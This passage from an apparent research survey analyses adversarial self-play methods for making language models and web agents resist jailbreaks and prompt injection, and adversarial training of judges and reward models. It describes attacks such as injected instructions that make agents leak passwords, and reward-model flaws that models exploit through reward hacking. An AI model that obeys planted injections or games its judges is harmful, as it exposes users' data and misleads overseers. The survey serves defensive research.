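MAGIC's results look excellent, but Qwen3Guard judged both the training and these tests. Wen and colleagues also ran HarmBench with GPT-4o as the judge. On plain harmful requests to the original Qwen2.5 7B, the two judges gave similar attack success rates, 25.0% and 25.6%. After training, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard specifically accepts, or GPT-4o could be stricter about the kind of response the trained model gives. Either way, the figures in the table are probably too low.

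Attacks that adapt to the model, again with GPT-4o as the judge, show a more modest improvement.

| Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Before MAGIC | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (a later system that builds up its own strategies) | 75.0% | 54.7% |

PAIR's success rate started at almost the same level in the AdvGame experiments and fell to 7.2%, so AdvGame seems considerably better than MAGIC against that attack. MAGIC did better against GCG. The judges and attack settings may differ, so small gaps between the two methods are weak evidence that either is better.

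Wen and colleagues extended the game to conversations by instructing the attacker to take earlier replies into account. The defender remained easy to break in conversation. X-Teaming, which makes ten attempts at each harmful goal, succeeded on 85.4% of goals, compared with 94.9% for the original model. The success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. If attempts were independent, a 43% success rate would be enough to achieve nearly every goal within ten tries, so the defender must resist some goals much better than others.

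General ability mostly survived MAGIC, with one notable exception. Qwen2.5 14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

AdvGRPO reduced attack success, relative to its starting model, by less than AdvGame did on every test they share. Its defender also refused more of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, as one might expect, since its training included harmless requests only in plain form. The advantage over AdvGame that Bullwinkel and colleagues claim on XSTest, with 93.6% to 95.6% of safe prompts answered against 81.2%, comes from different ways of measuring. They took AdvGame's figure from its own paper, where the original model had scored only 82.4%, and neither method changed XSTest results by more than two points.

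AdvGRPO did worst on DAN. During training, its attacker narrowed to a few framings, so the defender may never have trained against anything like a DAN template. Two published remedies that keep the choice of individual words more varied did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies, much as GPO rewarded prompts that differed in meaning. MAGIC's much better DAN results may be partly due to the 20 strategies its attacker learned at the start, although no experiment isolates their effect.

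Training against a stronger attacker seems to make the defender more robust. AdvGRPO's defender failed on 8.1% of HarmBench prompts and 31.7% of WildJailbreak prompts when trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, compared with 4.7% and 21.2% when trained against the larger one. But the defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer harmless jailbreak-style prompts (88.8% instead of 95.6%), so some of the improvement may come from refusing more often.

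Bullwinkel and colleagues removed features of AdvGRPO one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. The full method's attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The average was 32.1% without the head start and 30.4% without separate normalisation, with standard deviations of 16.9 and 14.9 points. With only three runs each, differences of this size could easily be chance, although removing any feature raised the average on nearly every test. This variation is also a reason to be cautious about comparisons that give a single figure for each method, including AdvGRPO's own comparison with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam.

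### One adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues separated the roles with much less memory. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each role. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted version is

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $W$ stays fixed and training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers and an adapter of rank 16, training changes 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Developers can release the original model with the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's private.

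ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's zero-sum rewards and prompts, so the two methods are fairly similar. The table lists the rates for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1% | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6% | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6% |
| DAN | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0% | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3% | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6% |
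| HarmBench jailbreaks | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8% | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6% | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 28.2 / 23.4 / 12.2% | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9% | 14.6 / 11.6 / 13.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2% | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4% | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8% |

ABS did clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3 billion parameters, about equally well at 7 billion and mostly worse at 14 billion. It also reduced the smallest model's general ability less. That model's average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests fell from 74.5% to 73.8% with ABS and to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam. This could be because ABS separates the attacker and defender roles, or because its adapters change fewer weights.

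Some details make the comparison less favourable to ABS. La Malfa and colleagues tried several adapter sizes and stopping points for the two smaller models, and their main results use the ones with the lowest attack success rates. If they chose these using the test results, ABS looks better than it is. They also say that ABS improved the 7B model's XSTest score to 91.5%, but their main results give 88.4%. Self-RedTeam also does much worse in their tests than in Liu and colleagues' own. After training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 3B model 88.5% of the time in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, compared with 53.9% in Liu and colleagues'.

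One 7B run collapsed into nonsense, typically a long string of exclamation marks, yet its attack success rate was 100% on both WildJailbreak and DAN. Because this output is harmless, the tests must have counted almost anything other than a refusal as a success. The WildJailbreak and DAN figures are therefore better read as rates of not refusing than as rates of harm.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested the attackers directly, on 100 harmful requests with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In a cross-play tournament, the ABS attacker faced the Self-RedTeam defender of the same size, and the Self-RedTeam attacker faced the ABS defender. Both attackers also faced the original model.

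| Attacker | Original model, 3B | Opposing defender, 3B | Original model, 7B | Opposing defender, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 35% | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 6% | 9% | 6% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is much more permissive. But the ABS attacker is about twice as effective against the original model, so it would probably score higher against any defender. A fairer measure is how much each defender reduced its opponent's success rate relative to the original model. At 3 billion parameters, the ABS defender reduced it by two thirds and the Self-RedTeam defender by half. At 7 billion, the reductions were a third and a quarter, respectively. With only 100 requests, these differences are too small to show that either defender is better.

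The evidence that ABS trains a stronger attacker is much better. Its prompts were longer than Self-RedTeam's (an average of 233 tokens against 59 at 3 billion parameters) and disguised the request more elaborately. Part of the gap arose because the smallest Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of writing one.

### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

The AdvGame and MAGIC experiments both compare a learning attacker with a frozen one, a comparison missing for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's "fixed" attacker learned only to produce the right format, and MAGIC's had only its initial supervised training. All the results are for Qwen2.5 7B.

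| Method and measure | Original model | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame: HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AdvGame: WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame: DAN attacks | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame: Arena-Hard score | 55.5% | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| MAGIC: WildJailbreak attacks | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| MAGIC: harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
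| MAGIC: safe XSTest prompts answered | 94.0% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| MAGIC: AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.7% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

With a frozen attacker, AdvGame achieved nearly all of its improvement on HarmBench, 87% of it on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important, but it lowered all three rates by far less than pairwise judging or averaged weights did. The 8 and 5 points it gained on WildJailbreak and DAN are also not much larger than the variation between AdvGRPO's random seeds. However, these are fixed tests, and training the attacker might matter more against PAIR or TAP.

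In MAGIC, a learning attacker made the defender less resistant to WildJailbreak but much more useful. Training against an untuned attacker model gave the lowest attack success rate, 8.0%, but the defender then answered only 87.6% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. A defender trained on plain requests with no attacker answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts.

Wen and colleagues fairly describe the full method as the best balance. An attacker that keeps finding new ways to make harmless requests look suspicious may teach the defender to tell them from harmful ones. But the frozen-attacker version might just have ended up more cautious, and a different weight on refusals could have given it a similar balance. Comparing the versions at equal over-refusal rates would settle this.

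MAGIC also includes a test for forgetting like the one Ziegler and colleagues ran on their classifiers. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, but then the defender adapted and the attacker made less and less progress. They interpret this as the game approaching an equilibrium, although it could also mean that the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack.

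### How far the experiments support each design

Four methods use separate weights, but there is little direct evidence that separation helps. The comparison between ABS and Self-RedTeam doesn't isolate the effect of separation, and Safety Self-Play did worse with the roles split between two models. No experiment changes only the payoffs from zero-sum to non-zero-sum. AdvGRPO did about as well on WildJailbreak when the attacker and defender alternated every step instead of every ten (22.9% against 21.8%). It did somewhat worse on DAN (28.2% against 22.9%), but that difference is within the variation between seeds.

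| Method | Weights | Payoffs | Updates | Support from ablations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | Zero-sum, plus format and faithfulness rewards | Simultaneous | Self-play beats fixed prompts, mainly on WildJailbreak; sharing untested |
| AdvGame | Two full models | Not zero-sum | Simultaneous | Learning attacker helps a little, pairwise judging and averaged weights a lot; separation, payoffs and timing untested |
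| MAGIC | Two full models | Zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker | Alternating | Learning attacker reduces over-refusal but not attack success; separation, payoffs and timing untested |
| ABS | Frozen base, one adapter per role | Zero-sum, as in Self-RedTeam | Simultaneous, as in Self-RedTeam | Separation seems to help at 3B but not at 14B; payoffs and timing untested |
| AdvGRPO | Two models, each with an adapter | Opposed on harmful requests only, plus prompt-quality rewards | Alternating every ten steps | Weak support for the head start and separate normalisation; little difference from switching every step; separation and payoffs untested |

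## Experiments with tool-using agents and groups of models

Assistants increasingly work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks over several steps. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and a mistake can leak a password, not just produce a bad answer. Co-training therefore has to change so that the attacker plants instructions in the agent's surroundings instead of talking to it, and the defender has to finish a task as well as stay safe. Other experiments add more models, which give feedback, judge responses or work as a team.

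### An attacker that plants instructions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained a web agent to resist prompt injection. Their method, ARLAS, runs an attacker model and a separate agent model on BrowserGym, a simulated set of web tasks. The agent's prompt contains made-up private data about its user, such as an email address and a password. At each step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which the software inserts at a random line. The agent then reads the altered page and takes one action, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. The software checks whether the action contains any of the private data.

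An episode lasts at most five steps, and both models receive their reward at the end.

| How the episode ends | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | −1 | +1 |
| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The last row is not zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game. This is probably an advantage. The attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the agent, so it has to target the data. The agent also can't protect itself by refusing every task, because it loses if it does nothing.

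The drawback is that the agent receives the same penalty for a harmless failure as for a leak, so it has no incentive to protect the password on a task it cannot complete. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same task and provides no training signal when they all end in harmless failure or a leak. This matters because even the final agent failed 44% of test tasks with no attacker present. A smaller penalty for harmless failure would make a leak score worse than a harmless failure.

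The leak check also detects only exact matches with the private data. If an agent gave away a password in encoded form, the attacker would get no reward and the test would not count a leak.

### Training against past attackers

An agent trained only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist one kind of injection while learning to resist another, then have to relearn the first when the attacker returns to it. To prevent this, ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker after each iteration and trains the agent against a random choice from all the saved copies in every episode. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it can't earn rewards with tricks that work only on older versions.

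Safety Self-Play deals with forgetting by replaying old prompts. A saved attacker is more flexible than a saved prompt because it can write a new injection for each page. But as the population of attackers grows, the agent faces the newest one less often, in only about 7% of its episodes by the fifteenth iteration.

Before the game starts, the attacker and the agent both imitate successful episodes by larger models, because at first they are too weak to learn much from each other. The untrained attacker fooled the untrained agent only 2% of the time. The table shows how Google's Gemma 3 12B did on new BrowserGym tasks at different stages of training, with and without the final attacker.

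| Agent | Leaks, final attacker | Tasks completed, final attacker | Tasks completed, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 15% | 38% |
| After imitation | 53% | 22% | 50% |
| After 5 iterations | 45% | 25% | 51% |
| After 10 iterations | 42% | 30% | 54% |
| After 15 iterations | 37% | 33% | 56% |

Imitation produced most of the gain in ordinary task completion, but leaks fell mainly because of adversarial training. The final agent still leaked private data in more than a third of episodes, which is far too often to trust it with real passwords.

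To measure how much the population contributed, Wang and colleagues trained three other agents for comparison: one against only the latest attacker, one on tasks without attacks, and one against a frozen attacker that revised its injections with help from a second frozen model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. None of the models were trained on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of prompt injections against agents.

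| Agent's training | Attacker from the population run | Attacker from the run without a population | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 11% | 6.3% |
| Tasks only | 48% | 13% | 8.0% |
| Frozen attacker | 39% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Latest attacker only | 41% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Population of attackers | 34% | 6% | 5.4% |

The first column favours the population-trained agent because it had trained against that attacker and its earlier versions. The second column is better evidence, because the agent trained only against the latest attacker faced its own former opponent there and still leaked more often than the population-trained agent (10% against 6%). The differences are small but all in the same direction.

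The population seems to have had a larger effect on the attacker. Against the original agent, the attacker from the population run succeeded five times as often as the one from the run without a population. Both attackers had trained only against the latest agent, so perhaps a more robust opponent made the population run's attacker improve, although no experiment tests this explanation. Training against a frozen attacker produced about as good an agent as training against a learning attacker without a population. This fits the results for AdvGame, where letting the attacker learn added relatively little.

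The benefit barely carried over to other settings. On AgentDojo, attack success fell by less than one percentage point, and task completion rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. A second model, Qwen3 14B, got no safer in BrowserGym. The strongest attacker succeeded against it 12% of the time before training and 17% afterwards, although the agent's task completion under attack rose from 30% to 38%. Wang and colleagues point out that this model was already hard to attack.

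They also report that the injections grew more diverse over training. But they measured diversity across the injections of all attackers up to a given point, and that pool can become more varied even if each attacker repeats itself.

Later work trains against broader attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, so it can place malicious content in any of them. Its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which covers usefulness as well as safety, so in principle it could increase its reward by making tasks impossible, a problem ARLAS avoids. *CoER* (2026) also keeps a historical population while its attacker and defender train against each other. *SecPO* (2026) combines its own training method with adversarial training and reports an attack success rate of 8.8% for a model based on Qwen3.6 27B. It notes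 that adaptive injections had succeeded against an earlier hardened model, Meta-SecAlign, more than 95% of the time.

### A second model that gives feedback

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) replaces the attacker with a helper. Its method, WaltzRL, trains a conversation agent to answer the user and a feedback agent to suggest improvements. Both start from Llama 3.1 8B. The feedback agent labels whether each answer is unsafe and whether it is an over-refusal. If it finds either problem, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer once.

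Both models do well when the final answer is safe and does not refuse a harmless request, so they have no reason to work against each other. The feedback agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{feedback}}=0.65\,R_{\text{DIR}}\,R_{\text{label}}+\lambda R_{\text{label}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The dynamic improvement reward, $R_{\text{DIR}}$, measures how much better the second answer is than the first. $R_{\text{label}}$ rewards correct labels, and $R_{\text{format}}$ the right output format. Suppose each part is worth at most one point and $\lambda=0.25$, its value early in training. Advice with correct labels then earns 1 if it turns a bad answer into a good one, but only 0.35 if the second answer is no better. Because improvement counts only when the labels are right, the feedback agent gets no improvement reward for advice that helps despite a wrong diagnosis.

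In the first stage of training, only the feedback agent learns. In the second, both learn, and $\lambda$ is set to zero because good answers become so common that the feedback agent might otherwise learn to approve everything. The training prompts are 10,000 attacks from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench.

The table compares WaltzRL with simpler systems. The filter is Llama Guard 4, which replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal. FORTRESS is a set of attacks and harmless requests about national security and public safety, and was not part of the training data.

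| System | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | OR-Bench refusals | FORTRESS refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Trained alone, with filter | 7.3% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| Feedback without any training | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
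| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

WaltzRL greatly reduced unsafe responses, including on FORTRESS. Its reduction in over-refusal is less impressive, because it appeared on OR-Bench, whose prompts had also supplied the training data, and hardly at all on FORTRESS. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a feedback agent reduced over-refusal nearly as much. The fairest comparison is probably with the separately trained model plus a filter, which also uses a second model to check each answer. WaltzRL had slightly fewer unsafe responses than that system and about half as many refusals.

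Feedback can lead a model to answer a prompt it would have refused, whereas a filter can only add refusals. The content of the feedback matters. When the researchers gave the original model the correct labels in a stock sentence, it still refused 28.2% of OR-Bench prompts, more than it did with free-form advice from an untrained feedback agent. A model may need an explanation of why a suspicious-looking request is safe, not just a label.

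Two ablations help explain the results. When the conversation agent was not trained, the average over-refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 14.2%, while attack success rose only from 3.7% to 5.1%. Rewarding the feedback agent for the quality of the final answer instead of the improvement raised average attack success from 3.7% to 8.4% but slightly lowered over-refusal, from 7.6% to 6.7%.

WaltzRL keeps both of its models in use after training, whereas Self-RedTeam and GPO need only the defender. *The Alignment Waltz* does not report an attack success rate for the trained conversation agent alone, but even at the end of training, the revised answers earned notably higher rewards than the initial answers. The feedback agent asked for a revision on 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts and 43.1% of OR-Bench prompts, but it would still have to read every answer, which adds computation.

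The feedback agent was also a mediocre judge, correctly labeling 70.1% of WildJailbreak prompts and 60.6% of OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard supplied labels in both training and testing, so some of the gains may reflect its quirks. The paper acknowledges that all the attacks were fixed prompts, so the results do not show how WaltzRL would perform against an attacker that adapts to both models.

### Adding an evaluator that learns

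The judge stays fixed in most of these games, so the players can learn to exploit its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator alongside the attacker and defender. All three begin as copies of the same Qwen3 model, and training updates the attacker first, then the defender, then the evaluator.

The evaluator classifies each response, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal, and 1 for safe and helpful guidance. These are the payoffs of the zero-sum safety theorem. They reward the defender for doing more than refusing, provided that the evaluator can distinguish safe guidance from a harmful answer.

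For the attacker, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=\sum_i w_i R_i+R_{\text{sem}}-P_{\text{div}}.$$

$R_i$ depends on the response of target model $i$, and $w_i$ is that model's weight. The targets include models from other families, so that the attacker doesn't specialise in one defender. $R_{\text{sem}}$ rewards rewrites that keep the original request's meaning, and $P_{\text{div}}$ penalises similarity to earlier successful attacks. The penalty grows faster than the similarity. Before weighting, a similarity of 0.5 costs 0.35 points and a similarity of 1 costs 0.83. (The printed formulas give similarity a minus sign, which would reward repetition, but the text makes the intention clear.)

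The evaluator learns from the exchanges between the other two models and does not compete with them. Several other models vote on whether a response is safe, another group votes on whether it is useful, and the evaluator trains to match the majority. This avoids the compute needed to consult the whole panel every time, but the evaluator will tend to inherit any mistake that most of the panel makes.

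Training used only 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each combined with nine attack techniques. After ten iterations, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen on two sets of harmful requests, from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. The model's scores on reasoning, programming and instruction-following tests changed by at most one percentage point, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the reward for helpful guidance. However, they did not test over-refusal on harmless prompts, and a model can do well on tests such as mathematics while still refusing harmless questions about chemistry.

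The case for training the evaluator is weak. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% with 4 billion parameters, from 54.9% to 64.3% with 8 billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% with 14 billion. The largest evaluator had little room to improve, and the two smaller ones were still wrong more than a third of the time after training. The large gap in accuracy between the 8-billion and 14-billion evaluators is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. No experiment compares the full method with one in which the evaluator stays frozen, so the defender might have improved without training the evaluator.

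The evidence about the attacker is better. Tan and colleagues trained the attacker with and without training the other two roles at the same time, and with and without the diversity penalty. The diversity score in the table is close to 1 for varied prompts and 0 for identical ones, and the last two columns give attack success rates against two open models.

| Other roles | Diversity penalty | Diversity score | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
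|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Not learning | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Not learning | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

When the other roles didn't learn and there was no penalty, the attacker settled on practically a single template, which worked almost every time on the weaker model and almost never on the stronger one. Letting the other roles learn increased the variety of attacks much more than the penalty did. This matches what happened with Self-RedTeam's attacker.

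### Teams that defend themselves

Agents that work together can pass an attack on to one another. A common precaution is to add a separate guard agent that reads the messages and blocks harmful ones. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a guard adds overhead and that the system is defenceless if an attacker compromises the guard. They instead trained the working agents to resist attacks. An earlier method, *Evo-MARL* (2025), had the same aim but produced new attacks by mutating prompts and selecting among them. The attackers in AdvEvo-MARL are language models that learn, starting with supervised training on about 4,000 examples of harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks.

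Each defender receives 1 for a safe result and −1 for an unsafe one, and likewise for solving or failing its task. In the first half of training, safety has a weight of 1 and the task a weight of 0.5; then the weights swap. Apart from a small formatting reward, an unsafe answer that solves the task scores −0.5 in the first half, and a safe answer that fails scores 0.5. These scores are reversed in the second half, so the defenders finish training with an incentive to put the task before safety whenever they can't achieve both.

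The method compares each agent's reward $r_k$ with the average in its group $G$, which consists of all the attackers or all the defenders:

$$\hat A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}r_i.$$

Pan and colleagues say that this shared baseline encourages cooperation, but in the formula as printed, any reward for the team's final output cancels because every member receives it. If all three defenders fail in the same way, each is exactly average and learns nothing. The attackers' safety reward depends only on the team's final output, so they would learn only how to format their prompts. Since the attackers did improve, the software presumably differs from the printed formula. In the experiments, training was more stable with the shared baseline, and without it the defenders' responses became about 13% shorter late in training.

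The tests used teams of three agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's message. In a tree, two agents talk and a third summarises. In a complete network, every agent can message the others. The attacks gave one agent a malicious personality, corrupted the messages between agents, or tampered with the user's request. The table shows attack success averaged over the seven tests for Qwen2.5 7B. In the self-checking version, each agent checks its input for harmful content before responding.

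| Arrangement | No defence | Self-checking | One guard | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Tree | 28.4% | 22.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Complete network | 30.8% | 22.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |

The team trained with AdvEvo-MARL did best on average, so it could reasonably do without a guard. But a single guard with no special training achieved most of the same improvement and sometimes did better. In the complete network, for example, message-corruption attacks on science questions succeeded 5.6% of the time with the guard and 7.1% with AdvEvo-MARL. A guard with safety training might match the trained team's average. None of the three attacks targets the guard itself, so the experiments don't test the main argument against having one.

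Attack success depends only on the team's final output. Pan and colleagues also measured contagion, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. They write that AdvEvo-MARL kept contagion below 35% in every setting, but they also report 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 3-billion-parameter model when messages were corrupted in a complete network. In these cases, many agents behaved unsafely even though the team's final answer was usually safe. If such agents could send emails or delete files, they could do harm before the team gave its answer.

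Training against attackers that learn, rather than a fixed pool of prompts, lowered attack success by 12% in the malicious-personality test but made little difference in the other two. The 7-billion-parameter team improved slightly on mathematics, programming and science tests, while the smaller team's accuracy fell by up to 3%.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

A message can mislead a model by arguing for a wrong answer, even if it contains no hidden instruction. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) presents a method, persuasion-balanced training, that teaches models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, because a model that ignores every argument also ignores corrections. The method builds preference data from dialogues between models. The preferred response is to hold firm in some dialogues and to change position in others.

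The test for this has equal numbers of two kinds of case. In the first, the model starts with the right answer and its partner argues for a wrong one. In the second, the model starts with a wrong answer and its partner argues for the right one. A model that never changes its mind gets only the first kind right, and a model that always gives in gets only the second kind right. Both have an overall accuracy of 50%, so a model has to judge its partner's argument to do better.

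Training only on resistance made the models better at withstanding wrong arguments, but they lost the ability to accept right ones and their overall accuracy fell. Training only on acceptance generally did the reverse. Balanced training consistently gave the best overall accuracy. It also worked on Llama 3.1 70B with dialogues from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the data can come from weaker models than the one being trained.

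The damage from one-sided training is much like over-refusal, and the good arguments in the balanced data serve the same purpose as borderline harmless prompts in safety training.

Training models to balance resisting and accepting persuasion also helps when they work together. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the weaker 8B version, and the accuracy of their joint answer depended on which model spoke first. Training only for resistance or only for acceptance didn't remove the effect of speaking order and made the team less accurate. After balanced training, the team did well in either order.

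These experiments use questions with right and wrong answers, so it is easy to tell when a model should have changed its answer. But when a user keeps pressing for something harmful, there may be no argument that should persuade the model to comply. Training against single prompts has so far done little to help models withstand this pressure, and MAGIC's defender was still easy to break with repeated requests even though it was trained on conversations.

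## Experiments that train the judge against an adversary

The judge is a weak point in every co-training scheme because both players learn whatever it rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving at what the score is supposed to measure.

In GPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, a single reward model's score determines both players' rewards. If the model rates a kind of harmful response as safe, the defender earns full reward for giving that response and the attacker earns nothing for provoking it, so neither player is rewarded for exposing the mistake. If the model rates a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker will look for prompts that lead to this answer and the defender will learn to avoid it, which encourages over-refusal.

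Some of the earlier experiments dealt with the problem indirectly. Liu and colleagues retrained Self-RedTeam with a different judge, AdvGame's judge compared responses in pairs, and TriPlay-RL trained its evaluator to match the votes of other models. Four other papers train the judge itself against an adversary.

### Bad responses that score well

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack three of the top reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of how well they pick the better of two responses. Each had a different flaw. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the user's prompt. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. An assistant trained for long enough on one of these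 models' scores could learn to produce such responses.

Reward models can make similar mistakes about safety. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) gives the example of two responses to a request for a program that generates racial slurs, one a refusal and the other a set of instructions. After an automated search made 195 word swaps in the last few steps of the instructions, a reward model scored them above the refusal, even though the earlier steps were unchanged. The refusal also scored higher when it opened with a line announcing that the model had been jailbroken.

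### Adversarial Preference Optimization

A reward model becomes less accurate as the assistant's responses move away from the ones people labelled, and the usual remedy is to pay people to label new ones. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) tried to avoid this cost by training the assistant and the reward model against each other. The assistants were Alpaca and a version of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

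The game is

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The assistant $\pi$ is trained to get high scores from the reward model $r$, which is trained to score "golden" answers above the assistant's. People are meant to write the golden answers, but GPT-4 wrote them in the experiments. The reward model also continues to train on ordinary human preference pairs. Without those pairs, it predicted human preferences with only 56.6% accuracy, not much better than guessing, evidently because telling GPT-4's writing from Alpaca's is a different task from judging which response people prefer.

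With both kinds of data, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.6% over three rounds, although the reward model's predicted probabilities became less accurate. Accuracy had already reached 66.7% in the first round, before the assistant had changed, so most of the gain came from comparing GPT-4's answers with those of a fixed model. The game added less than one percentage point.

The better reward model also produced a better assistant. With DPO, the share of answers that beat the starting model's rose from 68.9% to 74.2%, and ties fell by the same amount. With rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the assistant on its highest-scoring responses, the share rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%. The DPO experiment lasted one round, so it doesn't test repeated adaptation either. The best evidence for the game is that its advantage grew over three rounds of rejection sampling.

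### Adv-RM: searching for overrated responses

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a separate attacker to find responses that a reward model overrates. The difficulty is knowing that a response is overrated without asking a person. Adv-RM relies on a second reward model for this. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is

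$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$ and $T(x)=0$, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21 points, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18. This rewards the attacker for responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. In a test with simulated preferences, replacing the large weight with equal weights for the two scores reduced the success rate from 93% to 16%.

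In the same simulation, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacker's responses (−0.70). This is a reason to use disagreement to find extreme examples rather than as a penalty throughout preference training, which is how some earlier methods used it.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on the three real reward models. They counted an attack as successful when the reward model scored the attacker's response above the alternative but an independent judge chose the alternative. The judges were human raters and two language models.

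| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By contrast, training an ordinary assistant on the same reward models for too long produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time, according to human raters. The 24% in the last column is a reason for caution about using language models to check other language models. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron belong to the same family and may share blind spots. The human figures are imprecise because people rated only 50 pairs for each method.

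### What retraining changed

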